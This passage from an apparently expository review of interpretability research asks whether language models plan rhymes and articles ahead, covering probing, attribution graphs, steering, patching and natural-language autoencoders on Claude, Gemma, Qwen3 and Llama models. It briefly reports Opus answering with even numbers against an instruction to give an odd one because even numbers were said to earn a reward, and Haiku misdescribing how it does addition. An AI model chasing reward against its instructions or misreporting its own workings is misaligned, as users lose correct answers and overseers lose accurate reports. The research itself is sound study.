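A probe that beats only chance or a word-frequency baseline does not meet K2. For couplets, meeting K2 would require ruling out that the probe relies on a copy of the first line's last word. One way to do that would be to use many first lines that end in the same word and test whether a probe can predict which of several possible rhymes the model will write. The copied word would be the same in every case, so it could not distinguish the rhymes, although the subject of the first line still could.

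Sion's own experiments show how easily a probe can mislead even at K1 and K2. Gemma-4-31B read a description of branching paths with rewards at their ends and had to choose between two first moves, A and B. Sion wanted to know whether the hidden state just before the answer contained information about the path the model did not choose. The first version of the test was to decode the last stop on that path. Sion abandoned it before recording any hidden states, because in all 300 pilot problems the last stop had the lowest reward in the prompt and could be identified just by finding the smallest number.

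The probe had to pick the replacement target, the second stop on the unchosen path, from six candidates. Sion counted a success only if the probe was right on both problems in a related pair, which random guessing would achieve about 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs. A predictor that saw only seven features of the prompt's text and the model's choice of A or B succeeded on 19.5%.

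This result does not show that Gemma had no information about the other path, because in further checks the probe could not reliably identify even the stops that the prompt named explicitly. Success on pairs rose to 69% when Sion represented the candidates by Gemma's hidden states at the points where it read each label, instead of by fixed vectors for the labels. But each problem had only two possible second stops, one on each path, so a predictor could recognize the chosen one and find the other by elimination. Such a predictor succeeded on 82% of pairs.

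Sion then designed pairs of problems in which elimination could not work. The unchosen path now forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and swapping parts of two lines in the prompt switched the two outcomes. Gemma's choice, the candidate labels and the hidden states at those labels were the same in both problems, so a predictor given only these would have to give the same answer twice and could be right at most half the time. The probe, which also had the hidden state just before the answer, was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. It did much better on two checks about the chosen path, at 88.6% and 75.6%, so it could read some facts about the paths.

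When the swapped lines came before the labels, so that the states at the labels could differ, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 70.3%. Sion treats these later results as exploratory and does not conclude that Gemma lacks a representation of the path it rejected. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did find information about correct paths that their models never wrote, but those models were much smaller and trained specifically on path-finding. Sion ran no K3 or K4 experiments.

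### Changing the hidden state

Ablation, steering and activation patching all provide evidence of type K4. Ablation removes something from the network's activity, for example by setting a feature to zero. If the model then stops writing "rabbit", the feature seems to matter, although removing almost anything can do some damage. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this by ablating random features, which occasionally made their models worse too. Strengthening random features did not make the models better, so an improvement is harder to produce by accident. Ravichander and colleagues point out that if a network performs just as well after losing some information, it evidently didn't need it, but a drop in performance may have another cause.

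Steering a network towards a word can show that a hidden state is able to produce that word, but it may be weak evidence of what the network does without steering. A vector that makes "rabbit" more likely everywhere would put the word in the poem whether or not the model plans its rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen found that when they steered too strongly, models wrote the target word where it made no sense. Steering is better evidence of planning when the words before the target also change to suit it.

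Activation patching avoids artificial values because the replacement state comes from a real run of the same model. But it replaces everything in the state at once. If the new state comes from a poem about the sea, the last word may change because of the new subject rather than the rhyme. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, since the network may hold the same information at another position.

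Attribution graphs trace which features influence which others, and can suggest where to intervene. Researchers build them by replacing parts of the network with more interpretable substitutes and holding its attention patterns fixed. The graphs can therefore miss features that the substitutes fail to capture, as well as any effect a feature has by changing where the network attends.

An intervention can also change a later word by changing the words before it. If the hidden state at 4 in the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is replaced with one from a run that had reached 14, the model will write 16, 18, 20. The number three places ahead has changed from 10 to 20, although the network represented neither number at that point. Likewise, a patch at a line break might change only the first word of the next line, and that word might then lead to a new ending. Experimenters can test for this by keeping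 the middle of the line fixed and checking whether the patch still changes the last word.

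## Does Claude choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Lindsey and colleagues made that check, among several others, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, wrote the carrot couplet. They expected to find that it did not plan. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of the work for general readers, they expected two separate paths through the network to the last word, one favouring words that rhyme with "grab it" and the other favouring words that make sense.

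### Features in place of neurons

To look for such paths, the researchers needed parts of the network whose roles they could recognize. Single neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The team used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It is a second network that learns to imitate Haiku's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the components that process information within each position. It uses features where the MLPs use neurons.

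Each feature belongs to one layer. It reads the hidden state there and, when active, contributes to the imitated MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the hidden state that reaches the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists how active each of that layer's features is, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ to bring the imitation close to the real output, with a penalty for having many features active at once, which keeps the list of active features short enough for a person to study. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active at each token. To label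 a feature, the researchers read passages on which it was active and looked at which tokens it made more likely.

### How an attribution graph works

Even this transcoder missed a good deal of Haiku's activity, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they therefore add the missing part back at every layer and position as an "error node", which affects later features but has no interpretation. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. With these corrections, the replacement network gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

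Holding attention fixed also makes the interactions between features simple. The input to any feature is a sum of separate contributions:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

In this sum, $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before the threshold, $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly $s$ acts on $t$ in this prompt. Tokens and error nodes contribute in the same way. Each term becomes an arrow in the attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens to the model's output token. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts that most influence the output. This removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. They then group features with related meanings by hand.

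Because the graph describes the replacement network, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, researchers strengthen or weaken a group of features in Haiku itself and compare the effects with what the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues finished labeling and grouping the features before they measured any effects.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of the couplet and had it write the second, taking the most likely token at each step. They then built an attribution graph for the last word, "rabbit". Much of the graph ran through the line break, the token before the second line begins. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which then fed into features at the end of the second line that make the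 model output "rabbit".

The model seems to have represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the next line, since both rhyme with "grab it" and the model reached both through its rhyme features. The earlier mention of a carrot could explain "rabbit" by association alone, but it would not explain "habit".

The researchers built another graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The "rabbit" features were also active there, and they promoted a group of features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a". According to the graph, "rabbit" influenced a word three places earlier in the line, which is backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues saw Haiku work backwards in one other case. When a user suggested an answer to a maths problem that was too hard for the model, it made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. The target in that case came from the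 prompt, whereas the model produced the target in the couplet.

### Changing the planned word

In the first set of interventions, Lindsey and colleagues altered features at the line break, weakening those for the planned words and the rhyme or strengthening those for other words and rhymes. They kept the rest of the second line as Haiku had written it, and the probability of the last word still changed a great deal.

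The researchers then tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. At one token after another, they weakened the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green". This had an effect only at the line break. If steering simply made "green" more likely wherever it was applied, it should also have worked at tokens closer to the end of the line.

When the researchers weakened "rabbit", Haiku chose a different connecting word in the middle of the line, one that suits "habit". They then had Haiku rewrite the whole second line, taking 500 samples for each intervention. The structure of the line changed along with its last word. With "rabbit" weakened, the line ended in "habit". With "green" strengthened, Anthropic describes the result as a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

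To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, strengthening "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and strengthening "rabbit" gave a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit". In a poem about boxes of books, strengthening "rabbit" gave pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In these examples the earlier words suit the new ending. One of the "rabbit" lines ended in "a timid hare" instead, so the feature may represent something about the animal as well as the word.

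The 70% figure measures how often Haiku writes towards a word that the researchers supply, not how often it plans its own rhymes. When the researchers looked for words the model had planned itself, they found features for them in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned at all.

### A feature for the word

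The "green" feature came from a different poem, in which Lindsey and colleagues had found it acting as a planned line ending. It is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings of it, and nothing in the feature marks the word as planned. It would also be active if Haiku were reading about a green door.

The representation of "green" counts as a plan only because of its role in the network's computation, where it is active at the line break, before the word has appeared, and affects what the model writes next. Haiku would need some other representation of that role to recognize "green" as its intended ending and not just a word it has come across. Lindsey and colleagues trace paths from the planned word to the words of the line, but they do not identify any state that represents having a plan. They also did not ask Haiku which ending it had in mind, and its incorrect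 explanation of how it does addition is a reason not to assume that it could have answered from the plan.

The features can represent alternatives, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was planning, not just predicting its own output, because it represented more than one possible ending and steering it towards one of them changed the line. They doubt that more complex plans could work the same way, because a fixed set of features could not include one for every possible plan.

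### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even in those, they say, the graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. The couplet is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but little evidence of how often it plans in other kinds of writing.

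Because attention is held fixed, the couplet's graph shows information passing from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the last position drew on the line break. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. Before an attention head, one of the units that move information between positions, passes anything on, it scores each earlier position:

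$$\text{score}(q, k) = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the hidden state at the position the head attends from, $x_k$ is the hidden state at a position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Each hidden state is roughly a sum of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. Kamath and colleagues applied this to a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads involved attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for aunts' and uncles' names from the scores, Haiku predicted common aunts' names instead. The same kind of analysis could show whether heads at the end of a couplet attend to the line break because a possible rhyme is represented there.

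The strength of the interventions is another reason for caution. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers usually pushed it to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they added a feature, they often made it much more active than normal. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they needed such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism, but these interventions may also put the network into states it would never reach by itself.

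The researchers also point out that some of the checks are nearly automatic. With attention held fixed, weakening one feature will almost inevitably weaken the features it feeds directly, because the graph's arrows are computed from the same weights. Effects further along are a real test, but the replacement network is less reliable there. In an 18-layer research model, it responded to changes much as the original did one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. The rewritten lines are therefore better evidence than the changes in features, because Haiku itself produced them and the graph only suggested where to intervene.

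All of this evidence comes from one model whose weights are not public. Anthropic released its graph-building tools for open models two months later (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and the results have not all matched those from Haiku. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found that intervening at the line break had no effect in two much smaller models.

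### Reading the plan as text

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic returned to the couplet with a newer and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method that puts hidden states into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used three copies of the model. One copy stays as it is and supplies the hidden states. Another, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state, without the text it came from, and writes a description of it. The last copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces the average error:

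$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the verbalizer's description, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the design is indirect because nobody knows what a hidden state means. Researchers therefore can't grade a description directly, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the state. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

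Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it". All five parts of the description mentioned a rabbit, and two also contained the word "habit". The description also included details that were not in the prompt, such as a heading that read "Foolish poetry!" and the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Such inventions were common and did not become rarer with training. When the researchers checked descriptions against the original texts, statements about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes, and the rabbit is clearly one here.

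A more serious problem is that the verbalizer is a whole language model. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed how much a small probe can do by itself, and the verbalizer is far more capable. If the hidden state contained only the carrot, the rhyme and the line break, the verbalizer might infer "rabbit" from those. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could infer more than the state contains. Its early training may even encourage such guesses, because before the main training it learned from summaries in which another Claude model listed what a reader would need to predict the rest of a text.

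Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the reconstructor on both versions. The difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta$, gave them a direction in which to steer Opus 4.6 at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

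With a large enough strength $\alpha$, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". It most often ended with "mouse" or "house", about equally often, although neither rhymes with "grab it". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the hidden state with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus, but Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently wrote "mouse" when they made the replacement at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

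The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made that word more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Opus had to give a random odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its hidden state and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no number. A comparable test for poetry would change the rhyme sound in the description without mentioning any word that fits it.

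## Do other models choose the rhyme at the same point?

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to choose a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the next line. In 2026 several researchers looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from four families. *Where's the Plan?* covers 14 models, some of them larger, and Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in the Qwen3 family. Jacopin studied two very small models, and in July 2026 corrected an earlier claim to have found Haiku's planning site in them. Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), covers four small models more thoroughly.

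All of these studies changed a model's upcoming rhyme word by changing a hidden state. Their results differ on which token's state matters and on whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Where it changed the rhyme | Words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, 1 to 32 billion weights | Steering vector added at one token | Last word of the first line in all models; line break clearly in only two sizes of Gemma | Favour the new rhyme |
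| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, 0.6 to 70 billion weights | Activation patching at one token | Last word of the first line in most models; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | No test |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Changing the strength of rhyme features | End of the first line, mainly in the 8B and 14B models | Change, but do not clearly favour the new rhyme |
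| Jacopin, July 2026 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Changing the strength of features, one token at a time | Last token before the rhyming word | No test |
| Jacopin, September 2026 | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights | The same, plus activation patching in Gemma 2 2B | Last token before the rhyming word; never the line break | The new word opens the line and the old rhyme stays |

### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

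Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light" and those that rhyme with "sing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged its hidden states at one token over 85 lines from each family and took the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{light}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sing}}\right)$$

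Here $\bar{x}_{\text{light}}$ is the average state for lines that end in the "light" family, $\bar{x}_{\text{sing}}$ is the average for the "sing" family, and 1.5 is a strength that worked consistently. They then gave the model a new first line from the "sing" family, added $s$ at the same token, and sampled second lines. They tried the last word of the first line and the line break after it, at every layer, and kept the best combination of token and layer for each model.

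Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In all but two, which rhymed poorly to begin with, steered lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

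*Where's the Plan?* reports much the same result from activation patching. The researchers wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model processed the "fright" line, they replaced its hidden states at the last word with those from the "fear" line. Doing this at all layers made Qwen3-32B switch to the other rhyme in 76% of samples, Gemma-3-27B in 85% and Llama-3.1-70B in 75%. The smallest Qwen3 model switched in only 1%. States from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the other rhyme. These percentages come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples for each.

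Hanna and Ameisen intervened on individual features instead of whole states. Qwen3 represents a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. They used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the strength of these features by −3 and added the features of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This success rate is moderate, but without any intervention, the 14B model rhymed correctly on only about 60% of the full set of 985 first lines.

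### When the line break matters

Steering at the line break was much less reliable. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly weaker than the effect of steering at the last word. They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and is active on the line break after a couplet's first line, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to line breaks, which fits the failure of line-break steering in that model.

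*Where's the Plan?* patched the line break at all layers in 14 models. Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes in 67% of samples, but none of the others did so in more than 7%. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in any of these studies, switched in only 2%. The paper's probes had suggested that the line break would matter in more models. When they were used to predict the rhyming word, the advantage of the line break over the first token after it grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

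Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In its early layers, only patching the last word of the first line had an effect. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break started to work, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). By then the network had apparently copied the information from the last word to the line break. Steering vectors gave the same pattern, succeeding 85% to 95% of the time at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

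The researchers traced this copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost exclusively to the last word of the first line. They ran the model on the "fright" line, replaced the last word's state with the one from the "fear" line, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the model on the original "fright" line and inserted only those recorded outputs. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the entire hidden state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

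Gemma 3 27B, however, still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to the line break. It did equally well when they blocked the last word of the first line instead, but failed when they blocked both. Later tokens in this model therefore seem able to get the rhyme either from the line break or directly from the first line.

### Jacopin's correction

Jacopin first described the main result of a study of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Haiku experiment, then withdrew part of that claim in the July 2026 version. Like Lindsey and colleagues, Jacopin had found a single token at which an intervention changed the rhyme, but it was a different token.

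One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word, with a third line ending in "about". At each token in turn, Jacopin weakened the features for words that rhyme with "about" and strengthened a feature for "around". The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the last token, but stayed at about 0.00000005 when it was at any other token, including the line breaks. Across 136 combinations of prompts and alternative rhymes in Gemma, intervening at the last token had the strongest effect in 70%. Since the next word was the rhyme itself, the model had nothing left to plan, and the intervention may simply have made it output that word.

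This result is compatible with both planning and improvising, so in the follow-up Jacopin tested what the position of the effect means. Strengthening random features also had the most effect at the last token, though a far smaller one. No random feature raised the probability of its own word above about 0.003, whereas the rhyme features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. Almost any intervention has the most influence on the next word at the last token, so the position of the effect alone is weak evidence of when a model decides on a rhyme.

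Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole fourth line. Strengthening "around" there made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The intervention was strong enough to control the next word but had no clear effect on the rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues had started from a line that Haiku had written and traced which features led to its rhyme. Jacopin instead selected features by the words they make more likely, so these experiments could miss a feature that represents a planned word without directly promoting it. To avoid missing such features, Jacopin also patched the entire hidden state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. The other poem's rhyme appeared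 in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that is not statistically significant. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. The two poems' hidden states differed measurably, so the line break carried some information about the preceding word, but Gemma 2 2B did not use it to choose the rhyme.

Other studies found an effect at earlier tokens, and Jacopin may have found none because the interventions differ. *Where's the Plan?* changed the rhyme in 59% of samples from a Llama model with one billion weights by patching the last word of the first line. Patching makes the network process the rest of the poem as if the line had ended in another word. Jacopin's interventions covered the equivalent word, but they added a direction that promotes writing "around". Later attention heads probably don't use that direction to get the sound of the previous line.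 The "around" feature also belongs to layer 22 of Gemma's 26, which leaves few layers in which attention could move it to another token.

Jacopin also questions Maar and colleagues' comparisons between models. A steering vector built by their method had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 may not disturb the two models equally. When Jacopin repeated the steering in Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, which could mean that steering sometimes damages rhyming instead of redirecting it. However, Jacopin steered the last token of the prompt at a layer four-fifths of the way through the network, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best position, which was usually the last word, in lower layers. The criticism affects the ranking of models more than the finding that steering at the last word can produce a chosen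 rhyme.

### Do the middle words lead up to the new rhyme?

Two studies, one by Maar and colleagues and one by Hanna and Ameisen, found that steering a model towards a new rhyme also changes earlier words in the second line. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did. These changes are evidence of backward planning only if they make the new rhyme easier to reach, and the two studies seem to disagree on whether they do.

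Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the last word of a second line that the model had written and having the model complete the line without seeing the first one. For example, nothing in "And stood for years, enduring every" indicates that the line should rhyme with "brick". If the model still tends to write "trick", the middle of the line must favour it. In every model, the completion belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often it fell into one of the other families. When they applied the test to steered lines, the model completed them with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their original rhyme.

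Hanna and Ameisen also deleted the last word, but they kept the first line and continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme. They then compared the middle written under steering with the original middle. The models produced the new rhyme equally often with either, which suggested that the steered middle did not suit the new rhyme any better. They concluded that Qwen3 shows little backward planning in couplets.

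The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $f$ be the first line, $s$ the steering, $m$ the original middle, $m'$ the steered middle and $r'$ the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues measured

$$P(r' \mid m')$$

and compared it with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen compared

$$P(r' \mid f, s, m') \quad \text{with} \quad P(r' \mid f, s, m).$$

Maar and colleagues removed every source of the rhyme except the middle of the line, so their test can detect a weak preference, such as "bathed in a golden" making "light" more likely. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering supplies the rhyme in both conditions. A model strongly steered towards rhyming with "light" can often produce a suitable word after either middle, which could hide the same preference. Both results can be correct, because the middle may carry some information about the rhyme without giving much help to a model that already has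 the rhyme from steering.

Hanna and Ameisen also ran the models without steering on the first line followed by the steered middle. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% after the original middle. The steered middle may have made the original rhyme harder to reach, but the test used only couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully, so the figure for the original middle was bound to be high.

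Neither test is conclusive about planning. In Maar and colleagues' test, the subject of the line could explain the result. First lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" are probably more often about light and darkness than lines that end in "sing". A vector made from them may carry some of that subject along with the sound, and a line about light tends to end in "light" whether or not the model planned it. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering changed the rhyme in only about 40% of cases, so many of the steered middles may come from lines that the model never wrote towards the new rhyme. Applying both tests to only the successfully steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

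### A plan, or a sound to look up?

A model that improvises its second line could wait until just before the last word to look back at the end of the first line, find the sound "-ight", and pick a word that fits. Steering at the end of the first line would change this model's rhyme too, because it would change the sound the model later finds, even though no state would have represented the coming word before that final step.

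Much of the evidence from last-word interventions is open to this objection. In one example from *Where's the Plan?*, the first line ended in "dark". When the researchers replaced the state of "dark" with that of "night" at the start of the network, the second line ended in "light". At that depth, the state contains little more than the word itself, so the replacement is almost the same as editing the prompt. It shows that the model rhymes with the word it has read, which few people would doubt.

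Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs for Qwen3 describe a process very like this look-up. The model shows little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect when a line of poetry is about to end direct attention back to the first line, which retrieves the rhyme sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. When they weakened the features, even the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed. The look-up therefore seems to produce most of Qwen3's rhymes.

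In Gemma-3-27B, the state at the line break is better evidence than the state at the last word, because it has to come from the network's own processing. But the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break attend almost exclusively to the first line's last word, so they may be copying "fear" or its sound there without choosing "appear" as the next rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* also leaves open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only when researchers insert a different state there.

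A test of whether the model has chosen a particular word should keep the rhyme the same. Maar and colleagues used the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and steered at the line break towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a change of sound could not explain a switch between them. Steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. This is the closest result in these open models to Haiku's separate "rabbit" and "habit" features, but it comes from one prompt. The researchers also computed the vectors from only a handful of lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light", so the vectors may again represent a subject as well as a word.

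Looking up a rhyme sound can also lead to a short plan if it happens early enough. Maar and colleagues traced Gemma 2 9B's rhyming after the line break to two attention heads, which attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. When the researchers steered the model from rhymes with "brick" towards rhymes with "pain", the ending of "And stood for years, enduring" changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Giving only those two heads the activity they had under steering reproduced 89% of the shift between these endings, and 59% to 93% across four couplets. Few words that rhyme with "pain" fit after "sun and", so the model had probably begun to favour "rain" two words before writing it. The heads usually affected the prediction only at a few tokens near the end of the line, which suggests that the model plans a closing phrase rather than the whole line.

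Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a small minority of Qwen3's couplets. For example, a feature that promotes "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". To test whether such features affect the words before the target word, they strengthened the features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. Steering towards "dream" sometimes produced "had a recurring dream", where "recurring" leads up to the target word. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had a context adapted to it.

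### What depends on the model and what on the method

In nearly all of these models, the end of the first line determines the rhyme, and intervening there can change it. This is good evidence that the models use the sound of the line's last word several tokens later. It is much weaker evidence that they have chosen the rhyming word by the end of that line, because the result would be the same if they looked up the rhyme only when they needed it.

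Larger models usually rhyme better and respond more strongly to steering, but size does not explain which ones use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. The difference might come partly from how the models divide text into tokens. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. This can't be the whole explanation, since patching the line break has no effect in the smaller Gemma 3 models either. Instruction training isn't the cause, because Maar and colleagues found the effect in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

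Planning may also have been harder for Hanna and Ameisen to find because they studied Qwen3 models, which rhyme poorly. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-trained Qwen3 8B, which has eight times as many weights.

The conclusions about position depend the most on method. Jacopin found a single effective token largely because he tested the word immediately before the rhyme. The finding that the line break has no effect in small models is more secure, since Jacopin and *Where's the Plan?* both reached it by patching the whole state. Jacopin raises the possibility that small models improvise their rhymes, but he infers this from missing evidence and does not claim to have refuted planning. Maar and colleagues also point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse Haiku's activity on the last word of the first line,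 so it is unclear whether Haiku relies on the line break alone or, like Gemma 3 27B, can also draw the rhyme from the line before it.

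## How does a model choose "a" or "an" before it names the noun?

English articles are a simpler case than rhyming poetry, where the middle of a line can fit many endings, so it is hard to tell whether a model wrote it to suit the rhyme. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the noun will be "accountant" and with "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The model writes the article first, so it needs some information about the noun to choose the article reliably. If a representation of "accountant" makes "an" more likely, that is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, with the planned word immediately after the article.

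A model can do fairly well by always writing "a", because most English nouns begin with a consonant sound. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-2 Large, an early model, came close to this. It predicted "an" only about 1,500 times in text that contained it 12,000 times. The researchers found one prompt, about picking fruit from an apple tree, that made "an" the model's top prediction. When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, the model switched to "a". Copying the activity of a single late-layer neuron from the apple run into the lemon run restored half of the difference between the two articles. The post does not explain how the model determined which noun was coming.

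### Small models know the noun but write the wrong article

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. Every model predicted "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights never predicted "an". Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes did, and only the model with 14 billion predicted it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

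When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the small models generally produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time. A small model can therefore work out "accountant" after reading "an", but it doesn't use that noun to choose the article one token earlier.

Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs to see how the more successful models choose the article. In the 14B model, features for accounting and for words that begin with "acc" were active at "is", before the model had written the article or the noun. These features activated others that promote "an". As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the noun features don't mark the word as planned.

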